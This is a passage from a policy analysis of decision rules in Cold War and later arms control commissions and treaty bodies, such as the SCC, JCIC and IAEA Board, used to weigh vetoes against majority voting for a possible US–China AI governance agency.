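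American officials wanted an agreement that would also cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. China's disarmament ambassador said on 6 February that his country would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage, and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. In their joint declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons" but set no limits and created no commission. The next day Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or among all three countries, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

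In December, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations in any format. He noted that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had held a formal dialogue on nuclear matters since 2010, without tangible results on arms control. So far, nothing has replaced New START or its commission.

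According to the Congressional Research Service, some American analysts argued before the 2021 extension for letting the treaty lapse, because they expected Russia's interest in limiting American forces to give Washington leverage in negotiating a replacement. Ten months after the treaty expired, that leverage had not produced any talks. It still might, but meanwhile both governments are free to deploy as many long-range weapons as they like.

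### What governments did outside the commissions

When a commission was deadlocked, each government could still act in several ways without the other's consent. The table shows the main options in the three disputes, including linkage, which means holding up something else the other side wants.

| Remedy | Who used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' channel | Gorbachev wrote to Bush about Krasnoyarsk in 1989; Obama wrote to Putin about the 9M729 in 2014 | Gorbachev's letter settled the radar dispute; Russia kept denying the missile charge |
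| Public finding | The United States, in all three disputes | The accused government first denied each charge |
| Linkage | The United States, by tying START to the Krasnoyarsk radar | The Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar |
| Matching countermeasure | The United States, by withholding New START data and notifications in 2023 | Russia did not resume its own reports |
| Suspension | Both sides under the INF Treaty in 2019; Russia under New START in 2023 | The INF Treaty ended six months later; New START's verification stopped |
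| Withdrawal | The United States, from the INF Treaty in 2019 | The treaty ended |

The accused side changed course only in the Krasnoyarsk dispute, where the United States used several remedies together. The public charge gave Moscow a reason to want the dispute over, linkage gave it more to lose by continuing, and the leaders' channel gave Gorbachev a way to end it. It is hard to generalize from one success, particularly since Gorbachev also had other reasons to want better relations with the West.

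When the obligation is to share information, a matching countermeasure creates pressure only if the other side misses the information. The United States withheld its data in response to Russia withholding its own, but by 2023 the Russian government was evidently prepared to do without much of the US data.

Suspension is hard to classify as a remedy because it can also be a way to escape inconvenient duties. Each government that suspended a treaty claimed to be answering a breach by the other, but no court had authority to decide whether the claim was justified. Under New START, Russia treated its suspension as a reason to refuse the meetings at which the two sides might have discussed ending the suspension. A charter could at least specify who may suspend which duties, on what notice, and whether the commission must keep meeting in the meantime.

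### Did the veto cause these failures?

A critic can reasonably say that the joint-agreement rule made the accused side a judge in its own case. The Soviet Union could reject the Krasnoyarsk charge for six years, Russia could deny the 9M729 tests, and the United States could treat its submarine conversions as valid over Russian objections. A commission with a neutral member or an arbitrator could have ruled on each question.

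The usual reply is that no voting rule would have bound a nuclear power, and the events of 2022 and 2023 are strong evidence for this. Russia had no veto over whether the BCC met, because the treaty required a session at the other side's request, but it still refused to meet. It also refused inspections and regular data reports, which were existing duties that needed no new consent. If Moscow ignored rules it had already accepted, it would probably have ignored a vote against it too.

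The outcomes also varied too much for the veto alone to explain them. The Soviet Union had the same veto over Krasnoyarsk in 1989 as in 1983, but by 1989 it had decided the radar was not worth keeping.

A similar case arose under START in 2007, when Russia flight-tested the RS-24, which was essentially its existing single-warhead Topol-M missile with several warheads. START prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile and required any new type to be substantially different from older ones. Podvig and Woolf say this would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional warheads.

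The United States apparently decided not to contest it. In the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), the two sides agreed to treat the RS-24 as a new type. To help inspectors tell the two missiles apart, Russia would mark the new launcher with paint or something similar and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. Because neither government wanted a dispute, the joint-agreement rule did not prevent a settlement. Their accommodation is open to question, since it stretched a substantive limit a long way.

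The reply to the critic is weaker where both sides want to keep a treaty but read a clause differently. The complaint about conversions was a case of this until at least 2021. A panel of engineers might have estimated how long it would take to restore a bolted launch tube, and an arbitrator might have decided what "confirm the results" required. Either side could have rejected the answer, but a government that values a treaty has some reason to accept an awkward ruling, and may find that easier than giving in to its rival.

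This might well have failed. A ruling against Washington would have put it 97 over the limit, and the Senate might not have approved a treaty that let outsiders make such a ruling. Settling the complaint would not have addressed the war in Ukraine, which Russian officials gave as a reason for refusing to meet, but it would have removed one of Moscow's grounds for accusing the United States of a material breach.

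In the 9M729 dispute, a neutral inspector might have helped establish whether the missiles were identical. But Russia would have had to admit the inspector, and the United States would probably have had to share intelligence it had kept from Russia for years. Changing the voting rule would not have secured either kind of access. The governments would have had to grant both in the treaty, before there was a particular missile to argue about.

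## Bringing other states into a body built for two

Once a third party joins a body of two, a majority is no longer unanimous, so the drafters have to decide whether the newcomer can block a decision. The US–Soviet commissions faced this question at the end of 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left its missiles, radars and test ranges in several new states.

### START goes from two parties to five

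The Soviet long-range nuclear forces were now in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Negotiators at one point considered making only Russia and the United States parties to START and treating the other three as "basing countries". According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty*, one reason was a worry that making the three full parties would imply that they owned the weapons on their soil. That would have conflicted with their joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. The three replied that leaving them out would not properly recognize their independence.

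Under the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, all four successor states became parties with equal standing, but they inherited the Soviet Union's rights and duties jointly, so the treaty's limits applied to their combined forces. The United States could still carry out only ten warhead inspections a year across all four countries, and the four divided among themselves ten inspections a year in the United States. Russians carried out most of these, though the other three states each took part in some, according to a State Department statement published by Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012).

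Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also had to give up every nuclear weapon on their territory within seven years of START's entry into force, while Russia kept its own. They refused to sign a protocol that singled them out, so each made the promise in a separate, legally binding letter to the US president. An AI agency's drafters could use similar letters if some new members had to accept heavier duties than others.

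The protocol left the newcomers' role in START's commission, the JCIC, "on a basis to be worked out" (Atomic Archive, *Lisbon Protocol (1992)*). The five delegations settled the rules in October 1992, in the commission's first numbered agreement. Two or more parties could sign an agreement if one of them was the United States. The United States then sent the text to the other parties, which had 30 days to accept it or explain their objections. A party that did neither was treated as having consented.

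The agreement took effect only when all five parties had consented, so each had a veto. But a party that had not signed had to object within a month, or its silence counted as consent. Any signatory could exempt a particular agreement from this rule if it gave its reasons, presumably so that a major decision would not take effect just because a party missed the deadline.

These rules named the United States but not Russia. On paper, the Americans and Belarusians could have met and signed something without the Russians, who could still have objected afterwards. This makes sense if the four successors together formed the other side. Similarly, the United States could call a special session to raise a complaint about any of the four, and any of them could call one about the United States, but Ukraine could not call one about Russia. A US–China body that admitted other states would need different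 wording, because its drafters would presumably want both governments present before anything was signed.

Some matters did not involve all five parties equally. Those that had consented to an agreement could temporarily observe it among themselves while waiting for the rest, as long as it did not alter anyone's treaty rights. The four successor states divided their costs without American involvement. One early text in the U.S. State Department's collection of JCIC agreements required only the United States and Russia to supply each other with equipment for playing back missile-test data. The United States added some extra equipment "as a matter of goodwill".

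The JCIC reached at least 56 agreements under the five-party rule, so the extra vetoes did not paralyse it. But the three newcomers were giving up their nuclear weapons and had little reason to obstruct inspection rules.

Ukraine had more leverage before START came into force, because every party had to ratify the treaty. It refused to accept a fixed date for joining the NPT, arguing that it could not commit its parliament. The parliament approved accession in November 1994, and START came into force the next month, more than three years after Bush and Gorbachev signed it. A state joining an AI agency might likewise be able to delay the charter more easily than it could block the agency's routine work.

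New START went back to two parties and a bilateral commission in 2010. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the treaty's preamble expressed "deep appreciation" to the three states that had disarmed.

### The INF Treaty's less active members

The INF Treaty acquired even more parties. The United States recognized twelve former Soviet republics as successors, six of which had never had relevant missile sites. Steven Steiner led the American delegation to the treaty's commission, the SVC, from 1988 to 2002. He told Budjeryn (*Forgotten Parties to the INF*, 2019) that Washington informed these six that the ban covered them but that the United States would not try to inspect them.

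Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan had one site each. As successor states, both had the right to inspect the United States, but the Americans asked them to say that they did not intend to. With the other parties' agreement, the two stopped attending the commission, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. They remained bound by the treaty but did not have to staff a delegation in Geneva.

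That left the United States and the same four successors as under START. The INF Treaty had never given the SVC a voting rule, and the active members seem to have managed by informal agreement. For example, the four successors divided the inspections of American sites among themselves. Belarus.by reported that all five states sent delegations to the session of 12–14 December 2017, one of the two that discussed Russia's disputed cruise missile.

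The additional parties could not keep the treaty in force once the United States withdrew and Russia declared it over. Belarus announced in September 2019 that it would keep observing its terms, according to Ivanova (2026). Budjeryn pointed out that Ukraine, the only successor besides Russia able to build such missiles, was now free to do so. A charter with more than two members should therefore specify whether it remains in force among the other members when one of the two main powers leaves.

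### The 1997 plan for the SCC

The ABM Treaty needed a succession agreement because some Soviet early-warning radars and a test range were in republics other than Russia, although the only working missile defence was at Moscow (US State Department, *Memorandum of Understanding on Succession*, 1997).

The five governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding* in New York on 26 September 1997. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine would have shared the single defence site that the treaty allowed the Soviet Union, along with 15 launchers at test ranges. They could also have kept using facilities in republics that did not join, if those republics consented. The arrangement for those facilities resembled the "basing country" idea that the START negotiators had dropped, but it applied only to states outside the treaty.

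The memorandum called for new SCC rules that reflected the "equal legal status of the Parties in reaching decisions". The delegations signed the new rules, the *Regulations of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1997), the same day. The regulations resembled the JCIC's rules but put more pressure on a party that stayed away.

| Step | JCIC from 1992 | SCC under the 1997 regulations |
|---|---|---|
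| Setting a session date | The United States and at least one other party | The same, between sessions |
| Agreeing a text | At least two parties sign, including the United States | All parties present reach consensus |
| Informing absent parties | The United States sends the text, with no deadline | The United States sends the text within 15 days |
| Silence for 30 days | Counts as consent unless a signatory has ruled this out | Counts as approval |
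| After an objection | The objector must attend the next session unless the matter is resolved first | The objection lapses unless the objector attends the next session or renews it in writing |
| Taking effect | All five have consented | All five have approved |

Suppose the American and Russian delegations had met alone and finished a text on 1 March. Washington would have had to send it to the other three by 16 March. If Kazakhstan received it that day, it would have had until 15 April to object. It would then have had to attend the next session or renew its objection in writing before the session closed. If the others amended the text to satisfy Kazakhstan, the procedure would have started over.

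This seems a fair compromise, because an absent government could still protect itself but could not delay the other four indefinitely by doing nothing. The compromise would have been harder on a small foreign ministry than on a large one.

The commission never worked under these regulations, because they depended on the memorandum, which all five states had to ratify. The Clinton administration said it would send the 1997 agreements to the Senate after Russia's parliament approved START II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements*. The administration never sent them, and the ABM Treaty ended in 2002.

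The five states had nevertheless been negotiating together in the SCC before 1997. They settled the rules for slower missile defences there, but Clinton and Yeltsin took up the harder question of faster ones at Helsinki and told their experts to finish an agreement, according to the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents (1997). The commission's text then implemented "the understandings reached" by the two presidents, according to a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had an equal legal right to refuse the result, but the United States and Russia had set its terms.

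### The Geneva committee and its co-chairs

Washington and Moscow made this kind of arrangement openly in the 1960s. In December 1961, they proposed a new disarmament committee to the United Nations. According to UN minutes, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, said the two delegations had agreed on its membership after intensive consultations. They kept the ten members of an earlier committee, drawn from the two Cold War blocs, and added eight neutral or non-aligned countries. The United States and the Soviet Union were the new committee's permanent co-chairs from 1962.

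Their influence came less from chairing meetings than from negotiating texts with each other between meetings and preparing the committee's reports to the UN. They sent the first report on the committee's behalf in May 1962. They did not chair every meeting; a delegate from the United Arab Republic chaired the 426th, for example.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of how this worked. The Americans presented a draft on 17 August 1965 and the Soviets theirs on 24 September. The two governments then did much of the hard bargaining with each other. On 24 August 1967, they gave the committee a common text. They left the article on safeguards (inspections of civilian nuclear material) blank because they had not yet agreed on it. They presented a revised text on 18 January 1968 and made further changes that March.

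The other members won some of these changes. In August 1967 the commitment to pursue nuclear disarmament was only in the preamble. By January it was an article of the treaty, largely because of Mexico, and the co-chairs had added an article protecting regional nuclear-free zones. In March they provided for further review conferences at five-year intervals. But the disarmament article set no deadline, and the treaty kept the basic division between states with and without nuclear weapons.

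Many states without nuclear weapons also wanted the treaty to protect them from nuclear attack. The co-chairs instead prepared a separate resolution for the UN Security Council and told the committee about the declarations they planned to make there.

The United States and the Soviet Union even agreed in private on how to describe the committee's debate. The *Draft of the Report of the Committee of 18 Nations* (1968) came from the American side and ended up in the records of the Soviet Politburo. It acknowledged that delegations held different views, and it attached their proposals and those of states outside the committee. The co-chairs were to send it to the UN on behalf of all the members. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, ten months after the common text.

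### Why the co-chairmanship ended

France and China had both tested nuclear weapons by 1964, but neither took part in the committee's work. By the 1970s, many UN members were unhappy about their absence and the slow pace of disarmament.

The Americans had begun to give other states a larger role. When talks with the Soviets on chemical weapons resumed in July 1977, Ambassador Adrian Fisher proposed that they agree only on "key elements" instead of drafting a whole treaty. Other states could then play a "concrete role" in writing it, which would help it win broad acceptance, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The Soviet representative said the idea deserved careful study.

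The non-aligned states had meanwhile secured a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, held in May and June 1978, and all 149 members sent delegations. Restructuring the negotiating bodies was a common theme of non-aligned speeches, according to *United Nations Special Session On Disarmament*, a report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency.

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing of France objected to the Geneva committee's membership and procedures. He wanted a body with closer ties to the UN and equal standing for its members, and said France would join such a body. China had long complained that the two superpowers dominated disarmament talks. Among the superpowers' own allies, Britain wanted to reform the co-chairmanship, and Romania, a Warsaw Pact member, wanted to abolish it.

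Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, saw no need to dismantle "well-adjusted machinery". He argued that any machinery could only be as good as the policies of the states represented on it. This is a reasonable point about the limits of procedure, but it did not address the objections of governments to their lower status.

The session replaced the committee with a new one that had 40 members, including all five nuclear powers, and a rotating chair. It also created a separate commission in which every UN member could discuss disarmament. Belgium had suggested this sort of division because it thought full participation conflicted with effective negotiation. France took its seat in the new committee in 1979 and China in 1980.

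By giving up a formal privilege, the superpowers brought the two missing nuclear powers into the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union could still negotiate with each other elsewhere, as they did on INF and START.

### The bilateral origins of the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose Board now decides by vote, also grew partly out of talks between Washington and Moscow. President Eisenhower proposed such an agency in December 1953, and the two governments discussed it privately in 1954 without reaching agreement. The United States then drafted a statute with seven friendly countries. In 1956 the Soviet Union joined an enlarged drafting group of twelve, which also included India, Brazil and Czechoslovakia. A conference of about eighty states approved the revised statute that October.

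The agreed IAEA statute left open how strict safeguards would be. Soviet delegates at first joined India in criticizing them. Moscow became more supportive around 1963, and the agency adopted a broader safeguards system in 1965. The United States and the Soviet Union then had to agree on the NPT's missing safeguards article before the treaty could require every non-nuclear party to accept IAEA inspections. They had no joint veto in the agency, but their cooperation made it much easier to strengthen its inspections.

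### Terms for newcomers

An agency built around the United States and China could give each new member an equal veto, but that would risk deadlock. If each member independently accepted 90 percent of proposals, two members would both accept 81 percent, five would all accept 59 percent, and forty would all accept about 1.5 percent. This calculation overstates the problem because governments don't decide independently, but it shows why a veto rule that worked for five members might not work for forty.

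Equal vetoes make most sense for a few states whose cooperation the agency must have. Ukraine's cooperation was essential to arms control because it had missiles on its soil. The nearest equivalents in AI would be states that host very large data centres or make essential chipmaking equipment. Even these states could share a seat or an inspection quota with one of the two main powers, much as the Soviet successors shared the rights of one side.

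Observer status is a smaller concession than membership. In the committee that prepared the 1978 special session, non-member states could take part in plenary meetings but could not vote. A similar arrangement would suit governments that mainly want information and a chance to comment, but it would not have satisfied Ukraine in 1992 or France in 1978.

The third option is for the two powers to draft rules that other states then ratify, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the NPT. This is probably the most practical way to start, provided the others see the text early enough to change it. Its main weakness is that a state left out of the drafting may later become important. France and China did not join the NPT until 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature, and another country could become a leading AI developer in much less time.

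The founders could set a date for revisiting whatever terms they choose. Under the JCIC's 1992 agreement, any party could demand a review of the five-party rules once a member had no strategic weapons left on its territory, or at the latest by the end of START's seven-year reduction period. All five parties had to take part.

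## Choosing between agreement by two and voting by many

Like most universal organizations, an AI agency with dozens of members could decide by vote instead of by mutual veto. The United States and China could then each win a decision over the other's objection, but each could also be outvoted. Economists have worked out when members of a group should accept that risk, and the treaty bodies for nuclear and chemical weapons have some experience with it.

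### Two costs of a decision rule

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the basic trade-off in choosing how many members of a group must agree before it acts. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, available on Econlib, they imagined someone choosing this rule before knowing what the group would have to decide.

That person faces two kinds of cost. Other members may make decisions that harm him, which Buchanan and Tullock called external costs. These fall as more members must agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because he can block anything that would harm him. But reaching a decision also takes time and effort, and some useful bargains never get made. These decision-making costs climb steeply near unanimity. When a proposal needs everyone's agreement, each member can hold out for most of the benefit, because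 its supporters can't turn to someone else who asks for less.

The best rule minimizes the combined burden of bargaining and of decisions that harm members who oppose them. Buchanan and Tullock saw no special reason to set the threshold at 51 percent. If a decision could take away a member's property or basic rights, that member would accept a lot of bargaining to keep something close to a veto, and might prefer no collective decision to losing a vote. A lower threshold makes more sense for routine matters.

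This reasoning fits the US–Soviet commissions fairly well. A bad joint decision about nuclear forces could have been disastrous for either side, and each had only one other government to persuade. The hold-out problem still exists between two parties, because each needs the other's consent.

The theory is less helpful here because it assumes that members can't tell in advance whether they will usually win or lose. Buchanan and Tullock warned that it had little relevance where people could predict permanent coalitions and one coalition had a clear advantage. The American and Chinese governments could probably predict the outcome of many votes on AI. The theory also counts only harm to members of the group, so it leaves out what a joint US–China decision might do to everyone else.

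### When nobody can enforce the result

Buchanan and Tullock had in mind citizens whose state could force the losers of a vote to obey, but no organization can do that to the United States or China. Maggi and Morelli's *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2006) models organizations whose members comply only when complying is in their interest.

In the model, several governments face a series of decisions about whether to act together, and the action works only if all of them take part. Each government then receives a benefit *B* and bears a cost, which is sometimes lower than *B* and sometimes higher. A government wants to act only when its cost is lower than *B*, and no government knows beforehand whether it will want to act on a future issue.

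The working-paper version, *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003), gives an example with two governments. Acting brings each government a benefit of 1 and a cost of either 0.5 or 1.2. If only one is willing to act, acting gives it 0.5 and leaves the other with a loss of 0.2, a combined gain of 0.3. Over many decisions, both would do better by promising to go along whenever the other was willing. But each time, the unwilling government could avoid the 0.2 loss by breaking its promise.

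Unanimity removes this temptation because the group acts only when everyone wants to. Under majority rule, an outvoted government complies only if

loss from complying today ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × average gain per decision.

Here δ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight a government gives the next decision compared with the present one. The fraction is the sum of the weights of all future decisions, δ + δ² + δ³ and so on.

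Suppose five governments are each equally likely to favour or oppose any action, independently of the others. If the action is taken, each supporter gains 0.5 and each opponent loses 0.6. A simple majority is the ideal rule, because three supporters gain 1.5 in total while two opponents lose 1.2. Averaged over all possible votes, it gives each government about 0.078 per decision. The loss of 0.6 is about 7.7 times as large, so an outvoted government complies only if δ is at least 0.88. If δ is lower, the best rule the five can sustain is unanimity, even though it gives each only 0.016 per decision.

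The discount factor is higher when governments are stable and the organization makes decisions often, so in the model, majority rule suits such organizations better. It also suits organizations whose members have similar interests. Majority rule depends on keeping the outvoted government in, and that government has more to lose by leaving when similar interests make membership more valuable. This holds even though similar interests also make unanimity easier to reach.

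Maggi and Morelli found that when the discount factor (δ) is in a middle range, the best arrangement is to require unanimity on sensitive issues and a majority on technical ones. In the five-government example, if an opponent's loss on one rare issue were 1.2 instead of 0.6, an outvoted government would comply on that issue only if δ were about 0.94 or higher.

A stricter majority would not solve the compliance problem. Requiring four votes out of five would make defeats rarer, but a government that lost would still have just as much reason to defect. Organizations do use two-thirds majorities, presumably to reduce the harm to minorities that Buchanan and Tullock worried about.

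The model suggests that a US–China agency should start with unanimity on anything important, because the two countries have rival interests and high stakes, and neither can be sure how long the other will stay. Maggi and Morelli also found that organizations may move from unanimity to majority voting as they grow, as the European Union has done in several policy areas. In their model, the reverse never happens.

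However, the model leaves out the risk that a government will vote for a limit and then secretly break it, which is a central problem of arms control. In the basic version, cheating by one member destroys the benefit for everyone, including the cheat. Maggi and Morelli also considered actions that can work without every member, but assumed that those who stay out get nothing, partly to avoid the complications of free-riding. A government that secretly exceeded a limit on AI training could keep its new AI model and still benefit from the other side's restraint. Unanimity removes one reason for breaking an agreement, but the parties would still need ways to check on each other.

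### What a veto costs

A simple calculation shows how much a veto might block. Suppose two parties consider a proposal, and each one's gain from it is a random number between −1 and 1. All values are equally likely, and the two gains are independent.

Under joint agreement, a proposal passes only if both gains are positive. Each is positive half the time, so both are positive a quarter of the time. A positive gain averages 0.5, so the two gains add up to 1 on average when a proposal passes. The expected joint gain is therefore ¼ × 1 = 0.25 per proposal.

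If every proposal with a positive total passed, even when one party lost, the expected joint gain would be ½ × ⅔, or about 0.33. The total is positive half the time, and it then averages two-thirds because small totals are more common than large ones. The veto therefore blocks half of the worthwhile proposals, but that half holds only a quarter of the value of all worthwhile proposals, since most of the very good ones benefit both sides.

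With *n* parties, everyone gains from a proposal with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the total gain then averages *n*/2. The expected total gain per proposal under unanimity is therefore (*n*/2) × 2⁻ⁿ. For five parties this is 2.5/32, or about 0.08.

A simple majority does much better for five voters. A supporter gains 0.5 on average and an opponent loses 0.5, so a 3–2 vote produces a total gain of 0.5, a 4–1 vote 1.5 and a 5–0 vote 2.5. Of the 32 equally likely ways the votes can fall, 10 are 3–2 in favour, 5 are 4–1 and 1 is 5–0. The expected total gain is (10 × 0.5 + 5 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.5)/32, or 0.47.

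| Parties | Unanimity | Simple majority | Every proposal with a positive total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

These numbers are a strong argument for voting in larger groups, but only if the losers comply. In the group of five, each member would have to accept a decision against its own interests on about one proposal in six.

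The harm a veto does also depends on how far the parties' interests overlap. A veto would block nothing worthwhile if the parties always agreed, or if whatever helped one hurt the other equally. It does the most harm when each side often wants things that the other mildly dislikes.

Package deals can recover some of the loss. Suppose the United States would gain 0.8 and China would lose 0.3 from one proposal, while the United States would lose 0.2 and China would gain 0.6 from another. Each proposal would fail alone, but together they give the United States 0.6 and China 0.3. If the two governments could always find a trade or payment like this, they would adopt every proposal with a positive total gain, and their expected joint gain would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

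In practice, each side has a reason to exaggerate its losses to get more compensation. Payments can also fail for the same reason as votes, because the side that owes a payment may refuse to make it. With five parties, packages could in theory raise the expected gain from 0.08 to 0.52, but any one of them could hold up the whole package.

Trading also works better for writing new rules than for resolving suspected violations, as the long dispute over the American silo shelters showed. If a government can always demand something in return for complying, it has a reason to keep a few violations to trade away later.

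An agency could also let members vote against a proposal without blocking it. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) argued in *Get Rid of Unanimity* for majority rule with a veto that members may choose to use. A government with mild objections could then record them and let the proposal pass. This makes little difference with only two members, but it might suit an agency in which the United States and China sat among many others.

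### The IAEA Board and Iran

The IAEA gives no government a veto, and each of the 35 members of its Board of Governors has one vote. Under the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board names the states most advanced in nuclear technology to the next Board, and the full membership elects the other 22 members, mostly by region, so the leading nuclear states can expect to keep their seats.

According to the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, the Board needs a two-thirds majority to set the budget, appoint the director general or change its rules. Most other decisions need a simple majority, including a finding that a state has broken the safeguards agreement under which it accepts inspections. Abstentions don't count, so if 12 members abstained and the other 23 voted, 12 votes would be enough for a simple majority.

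The Board normally works by consensus, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, so its votes on Iran are exceptions. It first found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, because Iran had failed to report nuclear material and the places where it processed and stored the material. According to the tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005), only Venezuela voted against, Russia and China abstained, and India voted in favour.

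The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. But the Board's resolution on Iran, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), deferred the decision on when to report. The Board reported Iran in 2006. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed several rounds of sanctions when it did not. Russia and China could have vetoed those resolutions but did not. The 2015 nuclear deal suspended the sanctions.

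The second finding, on 12 June 2025, concerned uranium traces and suspected nuclear work at places Iran had never declared. The vote was 19 to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against, and Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote (AFP, *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'*, 2025). The Board again postponed its report to the Security Council (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025).

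Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites later that month, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Iran later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. The Board voted three more times.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found non-compliance; postponed the report to the Security Council |
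| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found non-compliance; postponed the report |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Called for full compliance and information on enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Regretted that Iran had not corrected its non-compliance |
| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

Iran responded to the November resolution by cancelling an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The IAEA Board noted in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that by June 2026, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium for a year. This included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Iran's ambassador said the continuing war made safe access "materially impossible", according to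 The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026).

The 2026 report will probably achieve less than the 2006 one. China and Russia joined Iran in saying the new report had no legal basis, and either can veto new action in the Security Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Board's majority could name Iran as a violator, but a penalty binding on all states needed the consent of China and Russia, which had just lost the vote.

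An AI agency that relied on the Security Council for enforcement would face the same difficulty. Even if its own members decided everything by majority, the United States and China could each still block sanctions.

### Two ways to vote on an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any party can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let a party request an inspection to find out whether a suspicious event was a nuclear explosion. An executive council decides on requests under each treaty, but a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, while a test-ban inspection would need the council's approval.

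| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| Question for the council | Whether to block the inspection | Whether to approve the inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 to block | 30 to approve |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Outcome if too few vote for it | The inspection goes ahead | No inspection |

The figure of 31 comes from Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the votes of three-quarters of all council members to block an inspection. Three-quarters of 41 is 30.75. The council may block an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting state nor the state under suspicion can vote.

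Suppose only 20 members of each council supported an inspection and everyone else opposed it. The chemical weapons inspection would go ahead, because blocking it takes 31 votes and at most 21 members could vote against it. That rule favors the accuser. The test-ban rule favors the accused, because an inspection needs 30 votes in favor, and this one would fail by ten.

The weak point of the chemical weapons rule is that a government has to request an inspection. No state had done so by April 2018, when the United States, Britain and France struck Syrian chemical weapons sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that the disarmament specialist Paul Walker asked why the United States had not used the procedure if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them.

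The test-ban rule is also untried, because the treaty has never come into force. Its drafters argued over what evidence could support a request. Some states wanted to exclude national technical means because richer countries had more satellites and sensors. The United States insisted on allowing them and got its way, according to the American analysis in FAS's *Article IV*.

### How the two models compare

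**Participation.** Joint agreement makes it easier for the strongest states to join, because they can't be outvoted. But the voting rule doesn't seem to decide whether they join. The United States, Russia and China all joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives them no veto over challenge inspections of their own sites. The United States and China have signed but not ratified the test-ban treaty, even though it makes inspections much harder to approve. They may have accepted the chemical weapons rule because they did not expect anyone to use it against them.

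China would have some reason to distrust a general vote on AI. It voted against at least three of the four Iran resolutions the IAEA Board passed between June 2025 and September 2026. The United States, in turn, might be outvoted in a body dominated by developing countries.

Voting by many isn't reliably faster than agreement by two. Any member of the IAEA Board can call a meeting, normally at 72 hours' notice, but the Board didn't find Iran in noncompliance until September 2005, 22 months after the director general had reported the underlying breaches. After it made the same finding in 2025, the Board took nearly 15 months to report Iran to the Security Council. The SCC's speed also varied. The Soviets stopped the SA-5 radar activity within weeks of the American complaint, but the Krasnoyarsk dispute lasted six years. Deadlines with a clear default seem to matter more than the number of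 votes. For example, the chemical weapons council has only 12 hours to stop an inspection, which goes ahead if the council does nothing.

Voting has a clear advantage when a body has to name a violator. A bilateral commission can't find one of its members in violation unless that member agrees, so the accuser has to make the charge alone. The IAEA Board, by contrast, found Iran in non-compliance over Iranian objections. In June 2018, members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, voted by a majority of more than two-thirds to create a team to identify those behind chemical attacks in Syria. Russia's side lost a further vote on the matter that November by 82 to 30, according to The Moscow Times (2018).

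A public finding can make a quiet correction harder. Through the SCC, the Soviets could take down a net over a silo without admitting that it broke any rule. The November 2025 resolution may have led Iran to refuse inspectors, although a government that had just been bombed might have refused them anyway.

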